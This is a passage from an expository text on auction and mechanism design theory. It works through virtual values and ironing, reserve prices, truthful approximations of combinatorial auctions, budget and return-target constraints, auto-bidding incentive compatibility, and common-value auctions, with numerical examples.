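An example of an irregular case is a bidder whose valuation is $30, $40 or $80, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive the virtual value for discrete valuations like these, replacing 1/f(v) with the gap to the next valuation divided by the probability of v. The virtual value is 30 − 10·(½ ÷ ½) = 20 at $30, 40 − 40·(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 at $40, and 80 at $80. If the item went to the bidder with the highest virtual value, this bidder would beat a rival whose virtual value is 10 by bidding $30 but lose by bidding $40, so no payment can make this rule truthful.

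Ironing fixes this by replacing the two out-of-order virtual values with their probability-weighted average, which is (½·20 + ¼·0) ÷ ¾ = 13⅓. The bidder now beats that rival at both $30 and $40. Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that choosing the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, provided it is not negative, yields the most revenue any truthful auction can.

When the seller expects different valuations from different bidders, the revenue-maximising auction handicaps some of them. Suppose Ana's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and Ben's anywhere from $0 to $200. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200. If Ana values the painting at $70 and Ben at $110, their virtual values are 40 and 20, so Ana wins. She pays $60, the bid at which her virtual value would equal Ben's. Myerson explained that the handicap discourages a bidder with a high upper limit from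 understating his valuation.

Myerson required only Bayesian incentive compatibility, meaning that honesty is best on average, yet his optimal auction makes honesty best whatever the others bid. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that when bidders have finitely many possible valuations, any auction that maximises revenue under the stronger condition also maximises it under the weaker one, so the seller loses no revenue by insisting on the stronger condition.

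### The reserve price with two bidders and with six

Take two bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 1. Now φ(v) = 2v − 1, and the best reserve is ½. Without a reserve, the seller earns the lower valuation, which averages ⅓. With a reserve of ½ there are three cases:

- With probability ¼, both valuations are below ½ and the item stays unsold.
- With probability ½, exactly one is above ½ and the price is ½.
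- With probability ¼, both are above ½ and the price is the lower one, which averages ⅔.

Average revenue is 0 + ¼ + ⅙ = 5/12, or about 0.417, a gain of 25%. For any reserve r, the same reasoning gives revenue of ⅓ + r² − 4r³/3 and welfare of ⅔ − 2r³/3.

| Reserve | Revenue | Welfare | Revenue plus welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| ¼ | 0.375 | 0.656 | 1.031 |
| ⅓ | 0.395 | 0.642 | 1.037 |
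| ½ | 0.417 | 0.583 | 1.000 |

The reserve of ½ raises revenue by 1/12 and lowers welfare by 1/12, so the bidders together lose 1/6.

With six bidders, the best reserve is still ½, but it raises revenue only from 0.7143 to 0.7165, a gain that Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, put at less than a third of one percent. A reserve raises the price only when exactly one valuation exceeds it, which happens half the time with two bidders and about 9% of the time with six. Ostrovsky and Schwarz also cite Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that in symmetric single-item auctions one extra bidder raises revenue more than the best reserve does. With two bidders, adding a third would raise revenue from ⅓ to ½, while the best reserve would raise it only to 5/12.

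Reserves matter much more for ad slots. Suppose two advertisers compete for two slots, and the lower slot gets 0.7 clicks for every click on the upper one. Without a reserve, both are sure of 0.7 clicks and compete only for the other 0.3, so the seller earns 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1. With a reserve of ½ she earns 0.475. Even with six advertisers, Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculate, the reserve adds 45%. (Yahoo! tried reserves computed this way in a large field experiment.)

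### What a wrong distribution costs

Welfare optimisation needs only the bids, but revenue optimisation also needs F, and a seller can get F wrong by treating old bids as valuations. Suppose she has records from first-price auctions with two bidders whose valuations are uniform on [0, 1], and who each bid half their valuation. The recorded bids are then uniform on [0, ½]. If she treats them as valuations, she computes a virtual value of 2b − ½ and sets a reserve of ¼. In a second-price auction, that reserve earns her 0.375 on average, while the optimal reserve of ½ would earn 0.417. She would earn 0.333 with no reserve, so the mistake loses half of what a reserve could have added.

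She may never notice, because the shaded bids also make her revenue forecast too low. The forecast is 5/24, or about 0.208, and actual revenue is 80% higher.

Bidders in the new auction still bid honestly even if the reserve is badly set, because they cannot change it. Myerson made the general point that the distributions affect which allocation rule the seller picks, but once she has picked it, the payment formula keeps honesty optimal however wrong her estimates were. He added the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning that bad estimates can lead to poor revenue. Honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the seller estimates F from the same people's earlier bids, because those bidders can then shade their bids in one auction to get a lower reserve in a later one.

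The formula for expected revenue also requires independent valuations. Myerson gave an example in which they are correlated. Each of two bidders values the item at $10 or $100. Both value it at $10 with probability ⅓, both at $100 with probability ⅓, and otherwise they differ. The seller charges the winner her full reported valuation and attaches a side bet to every report of $10, under which the bidder pays $30 if her rival reports $100 and receives $15 if her rival reports $10.

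For an honest $10 bidder, the rival is at $10 two times in three, so the bet breaks even on average. For a $100 bidder, the rival is at $10 only one time in three, so if she reports $10 she loses an average of $15 on the bet, which cancels her expected gain from a chance to buy at $10. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller's average revenue equals the average highest valuation, $70. If the seller may never pay bidders, the most she can get on average is $66.67.

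The auction is only Bayesian incentive compatible. A $100 bidder who knew that her rival had reported $10 would gain $60 on average by reporting $10 too. Myerson also noted that the auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report $10, and that it relies on bidders being risk-neutral.

### Weighted objectives and quality scores

A designer may care about both revenue and welfare. Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that for any weighted sum of the two, the best auction maximises a sum of adjusted virtual values and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept her allocation. With equal weights, a bidder whose value v is uniform on [0, 1] has an adjusted virtual value of v + (2v − 1) = 3v − 1. This is zero at v = ⅓, so the reserve is ⅓. In the table above, that reserve gives the highest total of welfare and revenue, 1.037, while no reserve and the revenue-maximising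 reserve both give 1.

The weights preserve truthfulness if a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. Suppose a designer who wants to help small buyers multiplies every bid below $80 by 1.5. Ben's bid of $79 counts as $118.50 and beats Ana's $100, but a bid of $90 counts as $90 and loses. Because raising his bid can make Ben lose, no pricing rule can make this auction truthful. A fixed weight of 1.5 on all of Ben's bids would preserve truthfulness.

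Quality scores in search advertising are weights that preserve truthful bidding, at least within one auction. Suppose two advertisers compete for a single slot. The first bids $4 per click and users click on her ad 5% of the time, while the second bids $3 and has a click rate of 8%. Multiplying bid by click rate gives scores of 0.20 and 0.24, so the second advertiser wins despite her lower bid, which is the right outcome because showing her ad creates more value. Her threshold price is 0.20 ÷ 0.08 = $2.50 per click. Honest bidding is best for her because her bid changes neither her own click rate nor her rival's score.

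Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give the payments for the weighted versions of VCG in Roberts's theorem, where bidders value many outcomes differently. Each bidder pays the weighted loss she causes the others plus any loss in bonuses, all divided by her own weight. The division converts the loss into her own dollars, so she wants the same outcome as the designer.

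### When the optimiser takes a shortcut

The proofs so far assume that the optimiser finds the maximum. In a combinatorial auction, where buyers bid on bundles, this can take too long to be practical, so designers use shortcuts such as the greedy rule.

Two items, A and B, are for sale. Faye offers 10 for the pair and has no use for one alone. Gus values A at 7, and Hana values B at 7. Selling to Gus and Hana gives the highest total value, 14. The greedy rule accepts the highest bid first, so it sells both items to Faye. Suppose the designer adds VCG-style payments to this rule, so that each winner pays the value the others would have received under the greedy rule without her, minus the value they receive with her.

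If Gus bids 11, the rule accepts him first, turns Faye down and accepts Hana. The others would have had 10 without him and have 7 with him, so he pays the difference of 3 for an item worth 7 to him. Lying therefore gains him 4, while a truthful bid gains him nothing. His threshold price is 10, because any lower bid loses to Faye's. If the auction charges him 10, he loses 3 by telling the same lie, so bidding truthfully is again his best choice.

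Gus's lie raised welfare from 10 to 14, as one would expect with VCG-style payments. These payments make each bidder want the outcome with the largest total, as in the VCG proof, so she has a reason to lie only when the lie leads the algorithm to a better outcome. But to find such a lie, she has to guess what the others will report and how the algorithm will react, and a designer can't count on those guesses being good.

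VCG-style payments can also overcharge. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, rank bids by the average offer per item. One bidder offers 10 for A, another offers 19 for A and B together, and a third offers 8 for B. The averages are 10, 9.5 and 8, so the two single-item bids win. Without the first bidder, the rule would have given both items to the second for 19, so the first must pay 19 − 8 = 11 for an item worth 10 to her, although her threshold price is 9.50.

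#### Which approximations VCG payments tolerate

A VCG-style auction stays truthful if its algorithm always finds the best outcome in a set fixed in advance, because the auction is then VCG with fewer outcomes. Nisan and Ronen proved that, apart from exceptional ties, no other algorithm keeps a VCG-style combinatorial auction truthful.

The difficulty in the proof is that one bidder can bring about only some of the algorithm's outcomes by lying. To show that the algorithm would always choose a better outcome y in the set, the proof changes the bidders' valuations one at a time, so that each bidder comes to value her share of y enormously. Truthfulness forces the algorithm to keep choosing y throughout these changes, and then as the valuations change back.

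Selling all the items as one lot is a truthful example. With m items, it always achieves at least 1/m of the best welfare, but it can give a bidder an item that only someone else wants. If Faye stays away, Gus and Hana want different items, yet one of them gets both. Nisan and Ronen call an auction reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to her. They proved that no truthful VCG-style auction with a suboptimal algorithm is reasonable. The auction's fixed set of allocations must leave out some way of dividing the items, and if each bidder wants only her share under that division, somebody misses an item that nobody else wants. For a large class of cost-minimisation problems, such as choosing the cheapest network links for a broadcast, they found that the algorithm must be either optimal or, in some cases, arbitrarily bad. Their results don't cover randomised algorithms.

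They also proposed a remedy, the second-chance mechanism. Each bidder reports her valuations and may attach an appeal, a procedure that gives the algorithm other inputs to try. The auction keeps the best outcome it finds, judged by the original reports. Gus could report 7 and ask the algorithm to try 11. It would find the allocation worth 14, and he would still pay 3. A bidder who thinks of a useful lie can therefore report truthfully and put the lie in an appeal instead. The argument applies only to lies that bidders think of, so it doesn't prove that no useful lie exists.

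Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, tried to make profitable lies hard to find. They require that the algorithm never leave out a bid it could still accept and never return a total below the largest single bid. A small modification makes any algorithm meet both conditions. Finding a profitable lie is then NP-hard, so probably no fast method finds one in every case, even for a bidder who knows all the other bids. But this guarantee covers only the worst case. The greedy rule that accepts the highest bids first already meets both conditions, yet Gus's profitable lie could be found with one line of arithmetic.

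#### A greedy auction that is truthful

Lehmann and colleagues keep the greedy algorithm but change the payments. They consider single-minded bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle and places no value on only part of it. Their mechanism ranks bids by the amount offered divided by the square root of the number of items requested, accepts bids in that order and charges threshold prices.

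Faye's score is 10/√2, or about 7.07, just above Gus's and Hana's scores of 7, so she wins. She pays 7√2, or about 9.90, the bid at which her score would equal theirs. Gus could win by bidding above 7.07, but he would pay about 7.07 for something worth 7 to him. Lying about the bundle doesn't help either, because asking for extra items lowers a bidder's score and asking for fewer leaves her without what she wants.

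Welfare in this example is 10 out of a possible 14, close to the worst case for two items. With m items, the rule always achieves at least 1/√m of the best total. Let s be a bid's score and w the size of its bundle, so that the bid is s√w. Every bid in the best allocation either wins under the greedy rule or clashes with a winner whose score is at least as high. Bids in the best allocation don't overlap, so a winner with w items can block at most w of them. The squared scores in the best allocation therefore add up to at most the sum of s²w over the greedy winners. This is the sum of the winners' squared bids, which is at most the square of the greedy total G. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best total is at most the square root of the summed squared scores times the square root of the summed bundle sizes. The first factor is at most G and the second at most √m. Lehmann and colleagues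 also show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case, whether or not bidders are truthful.

The single-minded assumption can be plausible. Robert Wilson reported that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand mostly wanted all the sites in one area. But the proof needs the assumption. Suppose the auction ranks bids by average offer per item, a rival bids 12 for A, and Irma values A at 10, B at 10 and the pair at 30. If she is honest, she wins the pair, pays 24 and gains 6. If she reports only 23 for the pair, her average falls to 11.5, the rival takes A, and she gets B for nothing and gains 10. No payment rule can fix this, for the same reason that none could make the greedy rule truthful for Dora.

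### Converting any algorithm into a truthful auction

Lehmann's auction needed a specially chosen algorithm. Whether a general method can make any good approximation algorithm truthful while preserving the algorithm's guarantee depends on the kind of truthfulness the designer requires.

For bidders described by one number, Hartline and Lucier (2009) showed in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* how to turn any approximation algorithm into a Bayesian incentive compatible auction with essentially the same approximation factor. Their method is a form of ironing. For example, averaged over her rivals' valuations, the algorithm might serve the earlier bidder 60%, 30% and 90% of the time when her valuation is $30, $40 and $80. Because she wins less often at $40 than at $30, no payments can make truthful reporting optimal. The auction therefore replaces any report of $30 or $40 with a fresh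 draw from those two numbers, with $30 twice as likely as $40. Either report now wins half the time, and Myerson's formula gives the payments. The average value she receives rises slightly, from $30 to $30.50. The redrawn reports occur as often as the original ones, so her rivals face the same distribution of reports as before.

Results for bidders who value many outcomes differently came later. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010) gave a conversion that leaves each bidder only a small possible gain from lying, provided that she has few possible valuations. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) removed that gain, with an arbitrarily small loss of welfare. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) shows that no fast conversion exists for some simple settings, such as a single buyer whose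 value for a set of goods is the sum of her values for each, when the seller can hand out only certain combinations.

Maximising revenue from several different items has no formula as simple as Myerson's, but virtual values are still useful. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) reduces truthfully maximising any objective to maximising that objective plus a sum of virtual values, while ignoring incentives. For revenue, *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) makes the resulting auction exactly Bayesian incentive compatible, with negligible loss. All these Bayesian conversions require knowing the distribution of bidders' valuations or being able to sample from it. Other researchers train neural networks to find such auctions and must then test how truthful they are.

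Welfare guarantees are much weaker when honesty must be each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. With m items and arbitrary valuations, an algorithm that ignores incentives can get within a factor of about √m of the best welfare. In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, Qiu (2026) reports that the best known deterministic truthful auction gets within a factor of about m/log m. Qiu proves that no deterministic dominant-strategy auction can improve on this factor by more than a constant if it uses a manageable amount of communication, never pays bidders and never leaves an honest bidder worse off for taking part.

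Full reports are also impractical in VCG, since a list of valuations for every bundle of 30 items has over a billion entries. A practical auction instead asks questions in rounds. When items are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes a buyer want less of the others, a VCG auction of this kind finds the best allocation with few questions. Honest answers are then best as long as each rival also answers in line with some valuation. But a rival in a multi-round auction can see earlier answers, so he may punish one answer and reward another. Qiu proved that a deterministic auction in which honesty is best even against such rivals must lose a factor of welfare that grows with the number of items m, at least as fast as (m/log m)^(1/7). Nobody has yet proved a comparable limit for arbitrary valuations when honesty need only be best against rivals who answer in line with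 some valuation.

Randomised auctions do much better. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, study buyers who hold several price lists and value a bundle at the highest total that any of their lists gives it. Their auction achieves welfare within a factor proportional to log log m of the best possible. Twenty years earlier, the best known factor was √m. The seller approaches the buyers in random order and offers each the remaining items at posted prices, or sometimes offers everything as a single lot. No buyer can change the prices she faces, so reporting truthfully is best for her however the random choices turn out. With about log log m independent samples of each buyer's possible valuations, a seller can get within a factor just above 2.

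## Proofs: what breaks when bidders have budgets, return targets or shared information

The proofs so far assumed that a bidder knows her valuation, can pay any price up to it, and wants to maximize her valuation minus the price she pays. They also assumed that she acts alone, bids under one name, and considers only the current sale. Many real bidders don't fit this description. An advertiser may have $500 to spend this month, a manager may have orders to earn $4 for every dollar spent, and an oil company's valuation may depend on what its rivals' geologists found.

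### Budgets

When only one painting is for sale, a budget distorts bids in a limited way. Suppose Ana values the painting at $100 but has only $60. In a second-price auction she does best to bid $60, because a higher bid would only add wins at prices she cannot pay. She therefore bids the smaller of her valuation and her budget. If Ben values the painting at $80 and bids that amount, he wins, and a designer who reads the bids as valuations will wrongly conclude that the painting went to the person who values it most.

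With two prints on sale, Ana may have no bid that is best whatever the others do. Say she values each print at $100 and has $120, while Ben and Cleo want one print each. If she reports her valuations honestly in the VCG auction, she wins both prints whenever Ben and Cleo each bid less than $100, and she pays the sum of their bids. If Ben bids $80 and Cleo $50, she owes $130, more than she has. She can afford both prints only if the rival bids add up to at most $120. Her best report therefore depends on what Cleo, the lower bidder, bids: if Cleo bids $50, Ana should offer $70 for the second print, and if Cleo bids $30, she should offer $90.

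A poor bidder cannot outbid a rich one, however much she wants the item, so theorists usually aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome rather than maximum welfare. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no further trade could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Ben's purchase of the painting is Pareto-optimal because Ana can offer him at most $60 for something he values at $80.

Even this weaker goal is out of reach when budgets are private. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) proved in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* that no deterministic auction of several identical units meets all four of these conditions: it is truthful, it never pays the bidders, it never leaves an honest bidder worse off for taking part, and it always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome.

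If everyone knows the budgets, the economist Lawrence Ausubel's clinching auction meets all these conditions. The price per unit rises, and once a bidder's rivals can no longer afford all the units between them, the bidder secures ("clinches") the leftover units at the current price. Suppose two prints are for sale. Ana values each at $100 and has $120, and Ben values each at $80 and has $90. Above $45, Ben can afford only one print, so Ana clinches the other for $45 and has $75 left. The price then rises to $75, the most Ana can pay, and Ben buys the remaining print at that price, gaining $5.

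Now suppose that budgets are private and Ben claims to have $130. When the price reaches $60, Ana becomes the first bidder who can afford only one print, and Ben clinches the other at that price. He gains $20 instead of $5, and his payment is well within his true budget.

This example contains most of the impossibility proof. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that with public budgets, only the clinching auction satisfies all the conditions, as *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) recounts. An auction for private budgets would have to satisfy them for every combination of budgets, so it would always have to be the clinching auction, which rewards Ben's lie.

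The 2009 paper uses lotteries to keep bidders from misreporting their budgets. In the clinching auction, a bidder never gains by understating her budget, so the seller only needs to deter overstatement. When a bidder owes $60 and has reported a budget of $130, the seller can charge her $130 with probability 60/130 and nothing otherwise. Her average payment is still $60, but if her true budget is only $90, she has a 46% chance of owing more than she can pay.

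*Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) proves that when a bidder may value each item differently, no auction can be both truthful and Pareto optimal, even if it is randomised and budgets are public. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) gives a truthful and Pareto-optimal auction for bidders who each value all the items in some set equally, but both the budgets and the sets must be public. If the sets are private, an auction again cannot be both truthful and Pareto optimal.

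### Return targets

A bidder with a return target refuses to pay more than a fixed fraction of the value she receives. If Ana values the painting at $100 and her target is 2, she must get at least $2 of value for each dollar, so she will pay at most $50. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) characterises the truthful auctions for such bidders when both the valuation v and the target r are private. It replaces the target with the cap c = v/r, the most the bidder can pay per unit of winning probability. Subject to the cap, she still maximises value minus price.

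Hold the rivals' reports fixed, and let x(v, c) be a bidder's chance of winning and p(v, c) her average payment. The auction is truthful if and only if

- the payment per unit, p/x, never exceeds the reported cap,
- a bidder with a higher valuation who can afford the unit price of a lower-valuation report wins at least as often as that report does, and
- p(v, c) = v·x(v, c) − ∫₀ᶜ x(z, z) dz − ∫ᶜᵛ x(z, c) dz.

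The payment formula is Myerson's, with the integral split into two parts. The first part covers bidders without a binding target, whose cap equals their valuation, for valuations up to c. The second part holds the cap at c and raises the valuation from c to v.

The earlier lottery, in which Ben could buy any chance x of winning at an average cost of 50x² dollars, illustrates the formula. Suppose his valuation is still $80 but he has a target of 4, so his cap is $20. The unit price is 50x, so he can afford a chance of at most 40%, for which he pays $8. In the formula, v·x is 32. The first integral, over bidders whose cap equals their valuation, is 2. In the second, the chance rises with the valuation until it reaches 40% at $40 and then stays there, so the area is 22. The payment is 32 − 2 − 22 = $8.

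Without return targets, an allocation can be made truthful as long as it never falls as the bid rises. With targets, the payment formula may produce a unit price above the bidder's cap, and then no payments can make that allocation truthful while respecting the cap. The designer therefore has to choose the allocation and the payments together.

Without lotteries the problem is simpler, because the cap plays the role of the valuation. A bidder wins if her cap is above a threshold, and she pays the threshold. The seller can compute virtual values from the distribution of caps and run Myerson's auction on them, but a bidder who ties can profit by overstating her cap. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a cap of $50, and ties go to Ben. Ana can report a cap of $51, win, pay $50 and gain $50, since the painting is worth $100 to her. An ordinary bidder who ties gains nothing by winning. Zhuang and colleagues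 prevent the overstatement by requiring a winner's cap to exceed the threshold by a small amount, such as a cent, and charging her that cent too. Ana would then have to pay $50.01, which is more than her cap allows.

These auctions can earn revenue as close as the seller likes to the most that any truthful auction without lotteries can earn. They also earn at least 1/R of the most possible with lotteries, less an arbitrarily small amount, where R is the largest possible target. If no bidder demands more than $2 of value per dollar, the seller gets at least half of that maximum, less the same small amount. The proof compares both revenues with the maximum from the same bidders without targets. Removing the targets can only raise the maximum, and since every cap is at least v/R, selling on caps earns at least 1/R of the maximum without targets.

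Lotteries can help the seller here, although with one ordinary buyer no lottery earns more than the best fixed price. Suppose the seller knows that a buyer values the painting at $100 and considers every cap from $50 to $100 equally likely. The best fixed price is $50, which every such buyer can afford. The optimal price list that Zhuang and colleagues derive gives away the first 30% of the chance of winning and charges for the rest at a rate of $100, so certainty costs about $70. Because the buyer pays what the extra chance is worth to him, he is indifferent to buying it, and the model assumes that he takes as much as he can afford. A buyer with a cap of $50 takes a 61% chance and pays about $30 on average. Across all the possible caps, the seller earns about $61 on average.

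### Bidders who want value and have no use for the change

Some bidders don't care about profit as long as they stay within their spending limits. Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, give the example of a national telecom company in a spectrum auction. Its multinational owner sets the most the local team may pay for each package of licences, and the team tries to win the best package within those limits, placing no value on money left over.

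If such a bidder wants one particular bundle, she can safely bid her full allowance in an auction where winners pay their own bids and raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser. Bidding less saves money she doesn't value and may lose her the bundle, while bidding more could push her over the limit. The first-price auction is therefore truthful for these bidders, although ordinary bidders shade their bids in it, and the seller collects the full amount that winners were willing to pay. Fadaei and Bichler overstate the result when they add that no other payment rule is truthful. If the seller offers the bundle at a fixed price of $50, a bidder who can pay $50 gets it by being honest, and nobody else can gain by lying.

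But when bidders have different allowances for different bundles, Fadaei and Bichler conclude that no truthful auction can always collect the highest possible revenue. Suppose Ana may spend $100 on one print or $110 on a pair, and Ben may spend $80 on one print. The seller would earn the most by selling one print to each, for $180. But Ana prefers the pair, even at her full allowance, so she gains by hiding her interest in a single print. The most the seller can then earn is $110, by selling her both.

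The greedy rule accepts the highest bids first. It is truthful for these bidders if winners pay their own bids and no bidder values two bundles equally. It is also Pareto optimal. In the example, it sells Ana the pair at once. With n bidders, its revenue can fall to 1/n of the maximum, and Fadaei and Bichler prove that no deterministic truthful auction guarantees a better fraction. With two bidders and two identical units, a lottery guarantees three quarters of the maximum revenue on average.

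### Auto-bidders

Online advertisers increasingly leave the bidding to software. They report a budget or a target cost per sale, and an auto-bidder bids in many auctions to win as much value as it can within that limit. Because the advertiser no longer chooses bids, truthfulness concerns the limit she reports. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) calls an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible if an honest report does at least as well for her as any other, whichever equilibrium the auto-bidders reach.

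The second-price auction fails this test even though it is truthful for an ordinary bidder in a single sale. The proof is an example in which two advertisers, here called Jonas and Kira, compete for ads on four search queries. Jonas's budget is $20 and Kira's is $49. Each auto-bidder multiplies all of its advertiser's values by a single number of at most 1.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
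|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Jonas | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to Kira | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Jonas reports $20: his bids (× 0.7) | 1.47 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| Jonas reports $20: Kira's bids (× 0.91) | 0.91 | 18.20 | 22.75 | 91 |
| Jonas reports $10: his bids (× 1) | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Jonas reports $10: Kira's bids (× 0.217) | 0.22 | 4.35 | 5.43 | 21.74 |

When Jonas reports his true budget of $20, he can end up with queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1 to him, for $0.91 + $18.20 = $19.11. Query 3 would cost him another $22.75. Kira wins queries 3 and 4 for $35, and query 2 would cost her another $28. Neither can afford the next query, so their auto-bidders don't raise their multipliers.

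When Jonas halves his reported budget to $10, he wins more than before. He gets queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, and pays $10. Kira gets query 4 for $20. Query 3 would cost her another $30, bringing her spending to $50, one dollar over her budget.

Reporting a smaller budget helps Jonas because it rules out the first outcome. For him to keep queries 1 and 2 for $10, Kira's multiplier must be at most 10/21, or about 0.48. Kira must also be unable to afford query 2 on top of queries 3 and 4, which requires his multiplier to be above 49/90, or about 0.54. At those multipliers he outbids her on query 3 as well, so the two-two split cannot last. With his true budget of $20, Jonas might also have won queries 1 to 3 for $20, at multipliers of 1 for him and 0.43 for Kira. Reporting his true budget can therefore lead to either allocation, depending on which equilibrium the software reaches, while reporting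 the smaller one leaves only the allocation he prefers.

The example depends on the single multiplier. If Kira's software could bid separately on each query, it would also buy her query 1 in the honest case for $1.47. Alimohammadi and colleagues avoid this problem in their general model, where each query is a negligible part of the total and a single multiplier is an optimal strategy in any truthful auction. Let r be Kira's multiplier divided by Jonas's. Jonas wins the queries that he values at more than r times what Kira does. If both spend their whole budgets, then

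Jonas's budget / Kira's budget = r × (Kira's value for the queries Jonas wins) / (Jonas's value for the queries Kira wins).

As r rises, Jonas wins fewer queries, so the fraction on the right falls while the factor r grows. A larger budget for Jonas goes with a lower r and more queries if the fraction falls faster, but it can leave him with fewer queries if r grows faster. The paper constructs valuations for which he does lose queries. It then proves more generally that no truthful auction, with or without lotteries, is auto-bidding incentive compatible if it always allocates the query, treats bidders alike and keeps the same allocation when all bids are multiplied by the same factor. This holds for budgets and for target costs per sale.

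Suppose two advertisers, Jonas and Kira, bid on queries sorted from lowest to highest by Jonas's value divided by Kira's. Honest reporting is best if Kira's value never falls along this order and the ratio rises at a steady or slowing rate. The two then broadly agree on which queries are worth most. They don't in the example, where Kira's values fall from 100 to 1. Alimohammadi and colleagues infer that advertisers have little reason to misreport when competition is strong for every query, though their proof covers only two advertisers.

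Switching to first-price auctions helps only if the software bids in a restricted way. If it can bid separately on each query, the first-price auction produces the same outcomes as the second-price auction in the model, so honest reporting is still not always best. If every auto-bidder must use the same multiplier for every query, there is only one equilibrium, and honest reporting is best. But a single multiplier is no longer the software's best strategy in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting her campaign in two.

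In a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, which makes a single auction truthful. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) traces the failure of truthfulness under auto-bidding to this same rule. In its example, an advertiser sets a stricter return target and her bids fall. A rival now pays less for the slots he wins, so his software bids more for others. This raises the costs of a third advertiser, who gives up part of a slot he shared with the first, and the first advertiser ends up with more value than before. In a first-price auction with return targets, the platform can bid each advertiser's value divided by her target and charge that amount. Li and Tang show that reporting targets honestly is then a dominant strategy for advertisers who only want value, as it is for the telecom team that pays its bid.

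The definition may be too demanding, because it compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of a lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead assume that a cautious advertiser judges each report by its worst equilibrium and an optimistic one judges it by its best. They prove that when advertisers set target costs per sale, honesty is best for both kinds of advertiser in a second-price auction. The result covers any number of advertisers if the software can bid separately on each query, and two if it uses a single multiplier for all of an advertiser's queries. The proof for separate bids relies on equilibria in which some winners bid without limit, since their own bids don't affect what they pay. Real software may never behave this way.

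Liaw and Zhu leave out budgets. With budgets, a cautious advertiser can still have a reason to lie, even under the relaxed definition. If Jonas reports honestly, he may get only 42.1, but if he reports $10, he is sure of 72.1. An optimistic Jonas has no reason to lie, since his best honest outcome is also worth 72.1.

### Shared information

A bidder whose valuation depends on a rival's information cannot bid her valuation, because she doesn't know it. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 2000 that an auction can still be efficient under certain conditions. *Efficient Auctions With Common Values* (Ciupan, 2018) restates their mechanism and gives an example of two collectors who have each commissioned an estimate of a painting. Ana's valuation is her own estimate plus half of Ben's, and Ben's is his own plus a third of Ana's. Each knows the form of the other's valuation.

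Suppose Ana's estimate is 60 and Ben's is 48, so that their valuations are 84 and 68. Each submits a schedule instead of a number. From her own estimate, Ana can work out that if Ben's valuation is y, hers is 50 + y/2. Ben can likewise work out that if Ana's valuation is x, his is 40 + x/3. The auction finds the one pair of valuations that fits both schedules, 84 and 68, and gives Ana the painting. She pays 60, the valuation at which Ben's schedule would put his valuation equal to hers (x = 40 + x/3). This extends the idea of a threshold price. If Ana's estimate had been 36, the lowest that could still win, both valuations would have been 60, so she pays what the painting would have been worth to her at that estimate.

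Bidding honestly is best for Ana whatever the two estimates are, but only if Ben is honest too. Suppose Ben submits 60 + x/3, the schedule of someone whose estimate is 72. The auction then computes valuations of 96 for Ana and 92 for Ben, so Ana wins and pays 90 for a painting worth 84 to her. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy.

The mechanism also needs each bidder's information to affect her own valuation more than it affects a rival's, at least where the two tie for the highest. Suppose Ana's estimate s is her whole valuation, but Ben can make better use of the same information and values the item at 2s − 50. Ana should win if her estimate is 40, since Ben's valuation is then 30, but lose if it is 60, since his is then 70. She will report 40 honestly only if winning costs her at most 40 more than losing, and 60 honestly only if it costs at least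 60 more, so no price makes her honest in both cases.

Even when that condition holds, efficiency usually fails if a bidder knows two separate things. Suppose Ana's valuation is the sum of her taste and a quality estimate, and Ben's is 30 plus the same quality estimate. If her taste is 60 and quality is 20, she values the painting at 80 and Ben at 50, so she should win. If her taste is 20 and quality is 60, she still values it at 80, but Ben values it at 90 and should win. Ana's preferences are the same in both cases, so she will report honestly in both only if she is indifferent between winning and losing, which means winning must cost exactly 80 more. By the same argument, for tastes and qualities that add up to 70, winning must cost exactly 70 more.

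Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that this problem is general. When bidders have several kinds of information that affect others' valuations, no auction is efficient except in exceptional cases, even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. Ciupan constructs an efficient auction for one restricted case, in which valuations are linear in the estimates and no buyer wants more than one item.

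### When the seller's valuation is private too

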